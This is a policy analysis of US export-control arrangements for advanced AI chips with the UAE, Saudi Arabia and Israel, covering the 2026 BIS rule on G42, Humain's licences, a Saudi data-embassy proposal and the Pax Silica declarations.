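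G42 is also working on a "common operating picture", a monitoring system meant to show American partners how it uses their chips. The UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot that uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and every "token", a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. In its April statement about the meeting, the State Department had said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the system. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed it as a way to check that the clusters were being used in line with American export rules, and called it a "voluntary framework".

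Such a system could help with remote access, which counting the chips cannot detect. Suppose a company in Dubai rents a thousand chips for a month. The operating picture would show the customer's account, the size of the job and when it ran. If the job appeared to be training a large model, American officials could ask who owned the company.

The system would treat a front company with genuine papers as an authorised customer, so somebody would still have to investigate the company's owners. Another weakness is that G42 is building the system that monitors G42. Cryptography can prove that nobody altered a record after the system made it, but not that every chip was reporting. To check that, American inspectors would need to compare the records with the machines in the building, and the public descriptions of the system do not include a right to do so.

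### The UAE rule, clause by clause

BIS replaced this arrangement for some recipients on 10 July 2026. It did not have to invite public comments first, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from that procedure.

BIS first moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. This ended some restrictions on exports and on American help for Emirati missile and drone programmes. It also gave the UAE access to more licence exceptions, including Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers certain military, satellite and industrial goods. Exporters using this exception do not need an individual licence but must meet conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. In the UAE, unlike in other A:5 countries, only recipients that BIS has approved by name or category can benefit from it.

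The new status could have let every Emirati buyer get AI chips without a licence, because BIS does not normally enforce its worldwide licence requirement against A:5 countries. BIS therefore said in the Federal Register notice that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE. An exporter can skip the licence only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on an approved list, Supplement No. 8. For this reason, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs objects to reports that the rule removed licensing for the UAE in general.

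| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
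| Other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and the government's contractors and grantees. Without this exclusion, much of the Emirati AI industry could have claimed to be part of the government. For the agencies it does cover, including the Ministry of Defence, the approval has no expiry date and no published limit on the number of chips.

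BIS named the subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology in G42's approval and listed Core42, the group's cloud business, separately. It did not name Khazna, the subsidiary that builds and runs data centres. The American companies' approvals cover all their subsidiaries, but G42's has no similar clause, so Khazna may need its own approval to receive chips directly.

MGX, the Emirati investment firm, appears only in the notice's explanatory introduction, so Morgan Lewis advises exporters that they still need a licence to supply it. Senator Elizabeth Warren nevertheless attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

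A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not require the Commerce Secretary to consult the Defense and Energy departments, which have the right to review ordinary licence applications. The notice does not set a minimum security level for applicants.

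BIS also kept its controls on dangerous end uses and end users, even for approved recipients, so the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still holds. An exporter may also need a licence if it knows that the chips will train an AI model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Morgan Lewis, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberate ignorance is not a defence. The control on AI training would not apply if a Chinese retailer rented Emirati chips to train a shopping assistant.

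The phrase "all end users" probably does not close that gap by requiring approval for every customer of an Emirati cloud service, since a customer that rents computing over a network never receives the chips.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS says in the rule's introduction that both companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase.

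### Has the UAE earned the exemption?

BIS's case for the rule has three steps.

1. The UAE is a close military partner that supported the United States in the war with Iran.
2. It has effective export controls and has committed itself to preventing diversion.
3. A country with this record can receive sensitive technology on easier terms without harming American security.

The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India then shared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. A July 2026 headline in the Hindustan Times presents the rule simply as a reward for that support. As a wartime ally, the UAE has a reason to protect American technology from Iran, but this does not show how carefully it would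 screen a Chinese cloud customer, or whether its own intelligence services would try to obtain a model's weights.

The UAE's export controls are more relevant. Hussain describes them as the Gulf's only system for controlling dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and traces them largely to cooperation on nuclear energy. BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in export controls and stations its own export control staff there. But BIS says those staff watch for smuggling networks that might exploit the UAE's favourable status and its large transport hub. Customs controls can catch chips leaving Dubai but not a copied file or a rented server, so the UAE's record supports trusting it to prevent chip diversion much more than to protect model weights or control remote access.

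The argument is weakest in moving from a good record to an exemption, because a trustworthy partner could also have accepted published security conditions. BIS could have put G42 on the list and required it to maintain the Regulated Technology Environment, report to BIS and admit inspectors. The notice does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment.

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the decision would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he considered inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). There is a reasonable argument for his view. The list directs chips to a few organisations, mostly American, that US officials already know. G42's approval also lasts only nine months, so it could lose the chips it needs for the campus if there is a scandal before April 2027.

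### What the critics get right

Just Security disagrees, arguing that the security conditions lapsed with the licences that contained them, that Washington now has less visibility and less power to act, and that the UAE apparently made no new security commitments in return.

The point about licence conditions is largely correct for new shipments, because BIS cannot attach conditions where no licence is required. BIS expects the rule to reduce applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods, and each application was a chance to ask questions. The first batch of chips, which G42 had already received, may still be subject to licence conditions because the notice did not cancel the terms of existing licences.

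Some of the protections survive in other forms, as the following comparison for G42 shows.

| Protection | Before July 2026 | For new shipments since |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approves who receives the chips | Individual licences | The list in Supplement No. 8 |
| No unlicensed supply to companies with a Chinese parent | General export rules | The same rules |
| Limits on Chinese remote access | Licence conditions and a narrow rule on AI training | The narrow rule, plus new BIS rules from November 2026 |
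| Separation from Huawei technology | Licence condition | No published requirement |
| Reports to BIS | Licence condition | No published requirement; G42's monitoring system is voluntary |
| Physical and computer security | Licence conditions and the Regulated Technology Environment | The Regulated Technology Environment, with unclear legal force |

The surviving protections mostly concern who may have the chips. How G42 guards and accounts for them now depends largely on its own regime. G42 may well keep that regime, since it spent heavily on its reputation for security and will want another approval in April. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 also remains, though it covers only their partnership. But if G42 cut back its audits, American officials could not cite a published clause that it had broken.

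BIS partly closed the remote-access gap in November 2026, when it issued interim rules on rented computing power and chips rerouted through third countries. Elizabeth Dent, a specialist on American policy towards the Gulf, welcomes the rules in the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* but argues that significant loopholes remain. She wants independent verification of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships instead of diplomatic assurances, partly because of the company's past links to China. The public evidence does not show that the Regulated Technology Environment meets that standard, because nobody outside the two governments and G42 can say who verified what.

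Critics are right that Washington now has less oversight of G42 and less control over it, but they overstate the loss. BIS no longer reviews each shipment to G42 in advance or receives the regular reports that came with a licence. It still has staff in the UAE, can amend the list or let G42's approval expire, and controls the re-export of the chips from the country. The exemption covers only exports to the UAE and transfers within it, so a G42 data centre in Kenya, for example, would be subject to the rules for Kenya. Other state-backed Emirati companies cannot use G42's approval. Just Security therefore overstates the change when it writes that companies like G42 can now build huge data centres "at home and abroad" without the old conditions.

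These powers work best before a breach. If BIS learned in March 2027 that G42 had misused its chips, it could stop further deliveries, but it could not easily recover the chips already in Abu Dhabi. G42 has an incentive to import as many chips as it can during the nine months without licences, and the main limits are Nvidia's supply and how quickly G42 can finish buildings.

The public record supports the complaint about missing commitments. BIS praised the UAE's existing commitment to preventing diversion, but the only undertaking it described as reaffirmed was financial, including a promise to match Emirati AI projects with investment in American infrastructure. The governments may have agreed on security terms in private. If so, other buyers cannot learn what the UAE did to deserve the exemption, which matters because Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other Gulf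 and strategic partners.

### G42's unfinished conversion

American control of G42 is the most concrete benefit Washington may get in return. Emirati officials reportedly promised that the company would become American and that American investors would own most of it. Just Security acknowledges that this would give the US government more oversight.

Progress has been slow. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 4 September, described preliminary talks to bring in an American company as G42's majority shareholder. G42 was also considering a new entity in the United States and had not made a final decision. Neither G42 nor BIS appears to have announced a deal by early December, four months before the deadline.

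An American majority shareholder could appoint the board, replace managers and open the company's records to American auditors. A new American entity might do much less for security if the Emirati owners kept control and merely moved the contracts to it. In both cases the chips, the building and most of the staff would stay in Abu Dhabi under Emirati law. The UAE would also have to decide how much control to give up over the company at the centre of its plans for AI sovereignty.

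Conversion could even loosen the remaining controls. BIS gave the American companies on its list access to Strategic Trade Authorization and approvals that do not expire. If BIS moved G42 into that category after a change of ownership, it would lose the April deadline, its clearest means of pressure on the company. Making that move conditional on published audits and a right of inspection would be safer.

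BIS can also extend the current approval by notice, with or without a conversion. If G42 instead has to apply to stay on the list, it would need to do so by about 7 March 2027 to be sure of a decision before the approval expires. If BIS refuses or does nothing, G42 will again need a licence for each purchase, and officials can again attach security conditions.

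## The separate American arrangements with Saudi Arabia and Israel

If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the company will return to the licensing system that still applies to Saudi Arabia. American officials can attach security conditions to each of Humain's purchases. Most Israeli buyers need no licence, and the United States has negotiated with Israel mainly about joint research.

### The US–Saudi AI partnership

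The American and Saudi governments announced an AI memorandum of understanding on 18 November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the memorandum gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Kelley reports in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details to offer. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, issued a joint statement on a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Neither government appears to have published the memorandum or explained how it relates to the partnership.

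The joint statement is mostly about commerce. It covers the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure and applications, Saudi skills, and investment in both directions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*. The ministers also promised to "deepen shared security commitments", but the newspaper reports no protective measures or arrangement for inspections. The UAE's framework of May 2025 was only slightly more specific.

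Saudi Arabia made a more precise commitment in another agreement. It agreed to accept cars and parts that comply with the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, according to the same White House fact sheet. Those standards are public, so a manufacturer can look up the requirements for a brake and test whether it meets them. Saudi Arabia could not have made the same promise about data centres, because the US has no published standard for them.

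### What Humain has promised

The security duties that matter in Saudi Arabia come from Humain's chip licences. Before the first approval, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The November 2025 licence for 35,000 chips had the same conditions as G42's, which are largely undisclosed but include separation from Huawei technology.

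An inspector could check Amin's promise fairly easily by looking for Huawei equipment in Humain's buildings. But the promise would not cover equipment that other Saudi companies own, such as the telephone networks that carry Humain's traffic. It also would not stop a Chinese company from renting Humain's chips, or a Saudi official from copying a customer's model.

BIS checks compliance, but nobody has confirmed publicly that the licences include the inspection rights that Chavez expected. BIS stations an export control officer in the UAE but does not appear to have one in Saudi Arabia, which would make unannounced visits there harder to arrange. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) recommended publicising the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. The Commerce Department does not appear to have done so.

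Humain's American partners provide less of a second check than Microsoft does at G42. Chavez reports that Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 allows it to seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts, and calls for a joint compliance committee to meet every quarter. In October 2025, he found no published security agreement between Humain and either Amazon or Nvidia. Amazon will at least operate its own servers in Saudi Arabia, but Nvidia has little opportunity to see who is using the chips it sells to Humain.

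### Humain's chips and buildings

In August 2025 Humain planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 MW of capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The 35,000 chips approved in November were almost twice the 18,000 that Nvidia had announced as its first delivery. But Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill about 100 MW, which would be only half of the two sites' planned capacity.

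Some of the chips were working by the end of August 2026. At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips and said that government and business customers were already using it, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. Humain had also started a service on AMD chips for customers in the kingdom "and beyond", and Adobe was moving some of its AI work to Humain's Qualcomm chips. Combs (2026) adds in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's separate Saudi cloud project was ready to launch in 2026. Humain does not appear to have published the number of chips it has received, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the planned 200 MW is running.

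At Just Security's ratio of chips to power, the 84 MW that Humain added to its Nvidia deal in October 2026 would require about 29,000 chips. That would take up most of the November 2025 allowance, even if Humain had used none of it before. Humain will therefore probably need further approvals, if it does not already have them.

The expansion includes 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. How much this improves security, if at all, depends on who operates the machines, which the companies do not appear to have disclosed. If Humain operates them and the customer loads a closed model, the model's weights will be in a Saudi state company's building, managed by that company's staff. The customer would then need protections that work without Humain's help, such as keeping the encryption key in the United States.

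Aramco's purchase of 49% of Humain leaves the company under Saudi state control. Aramco is also contributing its AI and digital assets and expects to use Humain's infrastructure across its industrial operations, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The deal gives Humain an owner with long experience of serious attacks. In 2012 the Shamoon malware, which American officials blamed on Iran, wiped the data from about 30,000 Aramco computers. But the deal also gives Iran another reason to attack Humain, because disrupting its data centres could disrupt Aramco as well. Unlike G42, which has Microsoft on its board, Humain has no American shareholder on its board and no plan to become American.

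American officials still have a great deal of leverage over Humain because it needs approval for many more chips. Its target of 3 GW by 2030 would take about a million chips at Just Security's ratio of chips to power, or thirty approvals the size of the first. The leverage depends on BIS being willing to refuse approvals and on Humain not finding adequate chips elsewhere.

### The Saudi data-embassy proposal

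Saudi Arabia has proposed its own answer to foreign companies' worries about the host government. A "data embassy" is a data centre in one country whose contents are subject to another country's law. Estonia arranged the first in Luxembourg in 2017, to keep copies of its government records safe abroad. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to private companies. It proposed three kinds of hub:

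- A private hub is a data centre that a foreign government uses exclusively, under its own law and an agreement with the kingdom.
- An extended hub is a data centre that a company operates under a foreign country's law, with the agreement of both governments.
- A virtual hub is a service in which a provider in Saudi Arabia hosts customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the kingdom has designated.

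Suppose an American developer stored its model weights with a provider in Dammam, and a Saudi prosecutor wanted a copy. Under ordinary Saudi law, a local court might order the provider to hand over whatever it held. In a virtual hub under American law, only an American court could issue the order, and Saudi authorities would help carry it out. The developer's local staff would also have legal grounds to refuse to help the prosecutor.

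The law would protect the weights against open legal demands but not against secret copying. An intelligence service could try to steal them without going to court, and Saudi Arabia would still control the building, power supply and workers' residence permits. The law would complement encryption, which does not protect an employee from a court order. It would not exempt the data centre's chips from American licensing.

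The agreements between governments could be more useful than the change of jurisdiction. The United States could agree to a hub only if Saudi Arabia accepts a security standard and gives inspectors a right of entry. Both conditions would then rest on an agreement with Saudi Arabia, so they would remain in force even if BIS later stopped requiring licences. The conditions on G42's new shipments disappeared when BIS stopped requiring licences for them.

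The regulator's consultation closed in May 2025. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law since then or agreed on a hub with the United States, so American companies cannot yet rely on the law.

American export rules do not fill the gap. In November 2026 BIS deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company that wants to send a closed model to Riyadh must still obey the general bans on dangerous users and uses, but it decides how well to protect the weights unless the chip licence sets security requirements.

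### Israel's place in the export rules

Israel's easier access to chips was less secure than it appeared. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put Israel in the same restricted tier as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and from May 2025 that access depended only on BIS's policy on enforcing the rule.

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement on 19 November 2026 and restored the older ones for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Israel is in D:4, but the older requirements exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, as Israel is. If BIS has restored that exemption too, Israel now has access under the regulation itself, and BIS would have to amend the regulation to withdraw it. Saudi Arabia is not in Group A, so it still needs licences.

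The same rule gave Israeli data centres a security duty that they had largely escaped. Exporters of advanced chips to any country now need a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country. The threshold is roughly equal to 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and those already serving such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

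The rule also lets Washington put pressure on governments that do not need its licences. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by downgrading their export status or requiring new licences. This threat applies to both Israel and the UAE. However, it concerns Chinese customers and would not oblige an Israeli data centre to encrypt models or vet technicians.

### The US–Israel statement and the AI directorate

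The main bilateral document on AI is the *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), which American and Israeli officials signed in Jerusalem on 16 January 2026. It covers joint work on AI, semiconductors, robotics, space, energy and materials. Near the top, it promises to deepen collaboration on "research security and the protection of sensitive technologies", and it also calls for Israel to become a secure "Pax Silica node". The statement followed a July 2025 memorandum on energy and AI, which the Department of Energy announced in *U.S. and Israel Pledge to Work Together to Unleash AI Innovation* (2025).

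The statement is a political declaration by the definitions used earlier. It does not define a secure node, list protective measures or provide for inspections. It puts the Joint Economic Development Group, an existing forum for American and Israeli economic officials, in charge of overall direction. The two governments specified that the text creates no legal obligations or spending commitments. It does not mention access to chips, presumably because Israel already had it.

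Israel's new National AI Directorate leads the work on the Israeli side. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu decided to set it up to make Israel a world leader in developing and using AI, according to JNS's *US, Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem*. Its head, reserve brigadier general Erez Askar, presents Pax Silica and the joint declaration as part of a long-term approach that includes infrastructure, training and ties with universities, reports Alhurra, an American-funded Arabic news outlet. These tasks are about promoting AI, so Israel's separate National Cyber Directorate, which defends civilian networks, would be a more natural partner for American officials who wanted to write a security standard.

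According to Steidler's *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration*, Askar's most concrete plan is for joint applied AI laboratories in Israel, where researchers and companies from both countries would work together. The laboratories would put knowledge of how to train models at risk, a risk that Gulf data centres running finished models mostly avoid. They would need rules on who may join a project and what participants may take home, so they would be a practical place to turn the statement's promise of "research security" into requirements.

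### Israel as a supplier of security, and its record

At the signing, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar described Israel as a strategic asset to the United States, citing its intelligence cooperation and innovation, JNS reports. Israeli companies sell much of what a secure data centre needs. CyberArk, for example, developed tools that control the accounts of system administrators, the people best placed to copy a model's weights. Wiz, which Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025, looks for mistakes in how customers set up cloud services. Nvidia's networking business grew out of the Israeli company Mellanox, and its engineers in Israel design equipment that connects AI chips and can keep different customers' traffic separate.

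American companies now own or sell many of these products, so a Gulf operator can buy Israeli-designed security without dealing with an Israeli company. Israeli specialists could also help test a standard by attacking a trial installation. Such a test would be more useful than another declaration, but the January statement does not provide for it.

Israel's history of technology exports gives American officials reason for caution. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of its Phalcon airborne radar system to China under American pressure, because the radar could have helped China against American forces near Taiwan. In 2005 the two countries quarrelled over Harpy drones, which attack radar stations. Israel had sold them to China in the 1990s and taken some back for servicing. The United States suspended some cooperation on the F-35 fighter until Israel agreed to tighter controls, and in 2007 Israel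 passed a new law on defence exports.

The China disputes are old and led directly to the law, but they still matter for AI because both involved Israeli technology that the Israeli government had allowed its companies to sell. Better security or audits would not have prevented the disputes, because the two governments disagreed about which technology China should have. An agreement with Israel on AI security would need to settle that question for jointly developed technology, including any that the new laboratories produce.

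More recently, in November 2021, BIS put two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its trade blacklist for supplying tools that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials. Israel's defence ministry licenses such exports, and NSO's customers reportedly included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The skills Israeli companies use to defend data centres can also help their customers break into them. A data-centre owner would have reason to ask for independent tests of any Israeli tool with deep access to its machines, as it should for a tool from any country with a strong intelligence service.

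### The three arrangements compared

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement on AI | AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | Memorandum and Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 | Joint statement, January 2026 |
| Access to advanced AI chips | No licence for government agencies and listed companies | Licence required | Generally no licence |
| Security duties | G42's own regime; undisclosed conditions on earlier licences | Undisclosed licence conditions; separation from Huawei systems | General promise on research security |
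| Duty to screen for large Chinese customers | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Who can check | BIS, and auditors whom G42 has not named | BIS | BIS for export rules; nobody named for the joint statement |
| Next point of American leverage | Expiry of G42's approval, April 2027 | Humain's next licence application | A change to Israel's export status |
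| What the partner still lacks | A lasting approval for G42 | Access without licences; an enacted data-embassy law | A place in A:5; working joint laboratories |

Of the three partners, the United States has the least formal control over Israel, its closest military partner, and the most over Saudi Arabia. This ordering reflects how much American officials have trusted each government with weapons and other technology. It is not based on how well each country's data centres protect model weights, which nobody has publicly measured with a common test.

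### Would the others demand the UAE's terms?

Many people expect the UAE rule to prompt similar demands from its neighbours. They reason that Saudi Arabia and Israel lack the valuable privilege the UAE received, think they deserve it equally, and will be hard for Washington to refuse. If so, licence conditions could disappear across the region before anyone has written a standard to replace them.

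*Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE is the first Arab country with A:5 status. Saudi Arabia has an interest in gaining the same status because it competes with the UAE for data-centre customers. An American cloud company on the Emirati list can now send chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence but still needs one for Riyadh. Washington has treated the two countries equally before, when it gave G42 and Humain identical allowances on the same day. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE rule created revenue opportunities for American technology companies. Those companies would have similar reasons to support a Saudi request for A:5 status.

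Saudi Arabia does not appear to have complained publicly since July 2026. It may have done so privately, since the crown prince can speak directly to the president. Humain also has less need to complain while its business is growing under the licensing system, as the October deal with Nvidia suggests it is. A long delay to a large order would be a better test of whether it will tolerate the system.

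The United States has not publicly offered Saudi Arabia the terms it gave the UAE either. In November, four months after exempting the UAE's listed recipients, BIS rewrote the rules for chip exports and kept the licence requirement for countries in Saudi Arabia's position. The UAE exemption had therefore not quickly become a regional policy, but because the November decision applied to country groups in general, it does not show that BIS considered and rejected a Saudi request.

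BIS could also defend a refusal by pointing to the UAE's export-control system, which it cited in the Federal Register notice. Saudi Arabia lacks such a system, according to Hussain, but it could build one, and its demand for equal treatment might then improve security. On investment, which BIS also cited, the kingdom can already point to its promise to put nearly $1 trillion into the United States. If Washington accepted the money and overlooked the lack of controls, other governments would learn that they could buy the exemption.

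The argument is much weaker for Israel, whose companies could already buy AI chips without individual approval. The UAE rule gave named Emirati recipients nearly the same access. A:5 status would still help Israel with some military, satellite and industrial goods. The Israeli government does not appear to have asked for it publicly since July, and Washington has announced no change.

Israel now has a stronger case for a move to A:5 if it chooses to ask, because BIS moved the UAE there even though the UAE, like Israel, belongs to none of the four international export-control regimes. American officials can no longer treat membership as essential. They would have to justify a refusal by citing Israel's export record or its remaining listings in Group D. They could also ask for specific commitments on jointly developed AI in return for the move.

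## The Pax Silica group and its San Francisco Declaration

The United States also works with the UAE and Israel through Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Both countries have signed its two declarations, so the group is the most obvious place to turn their separate arrangements into a shared security standard. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have joined, and the group has not yet produced a standard.

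### How the group began and grew

Seven governments signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025. Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories the following month, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Many more governments signed at a second summit in June.

| Date | Who signed the founding declaration |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
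| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| 20 February 2026 | India |
| 25 June 2026 | Ten more countries, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands |

The count of ten for June comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and the three names come from *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on the same day. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives a total of 25 by August, so four or five others must have signed on other dates. ITIF also counts 35 countries that signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which is about spreading the use of AI. Signing that statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

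The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and consists mostly of beliefs and intentions. Its signatories agree to work together on investment security and infrastructure, and to reduce "excessive dependencies" on unreliable suppliers. They encourage partnerships along the whole supply chain, from refining minerals to "frontier foundation models", the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. This promise is probably the main attraction for the Gulf members.

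Only a small part of the declaration concerns security. The signatories "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The word "respective" leaves each country with its own rules. The signatories also want to build trusted information networks, including data centres, but the declaration does not explain what makes a data centre trusted or mention model weights.

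The declaration has no entry requirements either. A government does not have to show that it controls exports, screens cloud customers or inspects data centres before it signs. At the time of the June summit, a senior American diplomat said that critical technologies must remain in the hands of "trusted partners", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Signing shows that a country wants Washington to count it as a trusted partner, but provides little evidence about how well it guards chips. Signing also does not change the country's treatment under American export rules, because only BIS can change that.

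### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is more specific about what the group wants to protect. Ten governments, the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the UAE and India, signed it on 15 November 2026 at a retreat that Jacob Helberg of the State Department convened for the group's founders. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026). They do not appear to have announced signing it.

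The fullest account of the text is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release. The declaration refers to "Super Intelligence" (SI) where the founding text referred to AI. It divides the things that need protection into two categories:

- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities. The test is whether theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give someone a military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage or threaten security.
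- Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories want to prevent disruption, hostile control and unauthorised exposure of the data passing through these systems.

None of the detailed press accounts appears to mention model weights. Weights are arguably "software" or "knowledge", and their theft could bring a military advantage, so they probably belong in the first category. But that category is so broad that it also covers a chip factory's chemicals and an engineer's expertise, which need quite different protection. A data centre would probably count as critical infrastructure, so one in Abu Dhabi could fall under both categories.

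The signatories also proposed five working groups. Their subjects are:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of SI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

The last group is the natural one to write a standard for data centres. Such a standard may meet resistance within Pax Silica, because its American leaders have promoted the initiative as an alternative to restrictive AI policy. At India's signing in February, Helberg presented the partnership as a way to counter efforts that might limit technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Rules against theft need not slow innovation, and a company with valuable weights should welcome them. But the UAE or G42 could still argue that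 costly audits would hold back progress.

Officials have described the declaration's purpose in different ways. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, emphasises the aim of combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) gives the same aim but presents it as part of "Collaborative Sovereignty", the idea that countries protect their technology together while depending less on outside suppliers. The head of Israel's National AI Directorate said that real technological sovereignty "is not built in isolation". The term "Collaborative Sovereignty" does not appear in the State Department's account of the declaration, so it may be Israel's own description rather than one that all ten governments accepted.

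Collaborative sovereignty would require a real concession from the Gulf members. The UAE wants AI sovereignty of its own, but it would presumably have to give other members some say in how it guards its data centres. If Israel proposed, for example, that engineers from any member country could test the defences of any other member's data centres, the UAE would gain useful advice on Iranian hacking but would also show Israeli specialists where its systems were weak. Israel might be equally reluctant to open its own sites. The Israeli directorate wants a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure, but it has not said what access that would involve.

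### Is any of it a standard?

The State Department said that the declaration turned the group's principles into a partnership with "a common baseline and a path to act on it". This baseline is a shared description of what deserves protection, rather than a minimum set of protections that every system must have, which is what the term usually means in computer security.

| What the governments agreed | Nearest thing to a protective measure | What an auditor would still need |
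|---|---|---|
| A common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | Two broad categories with examples | A list precise enough to show whether model weights are on it |
| To safeguard these assets together | None | The protections that each kind of asset must have |
| Stronger enforcement of national policies | Each country's existing laws | Agreement on what those laws must require |
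| Less dependence on single suppliers | Buying from more, trusted suppliers | A limit on any one supplier's share |
| Five working groups | None | A deadline and a duty to publish results |

None of these commitments appears to come with a compliance monitor, a deadline or a penalty. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), a critical report on the initiative, likewise finds that the governments left open how they would carry out their commitments and how Congress and the public could evaluate the results. If an Emirati data centre kept an American model's weights on unencrypted disks, nobody could show that the UAE had broken the declaration, and the UAE would face no stated penalty even if somebody could.

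The commitment on enforcement also adds little to the one in the founding declaration. The definitions and the working groups are the new parts.

Both texts also treat the danger as coming from outside the group. The signatories call one another "aligned partners" and want to keep technology from "hostile actors". That fits the American concern about China, but a company that stores weights in the Gulf also has to consider the host government a possible threat, even though it signed the declaration as a protector. Anthropic's policy would let members of a credible, enforced safety regime worry less about one another. Pax Silica might eventually become such a regime, but it now has no means of enforcement.

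### How the group could produce a standard

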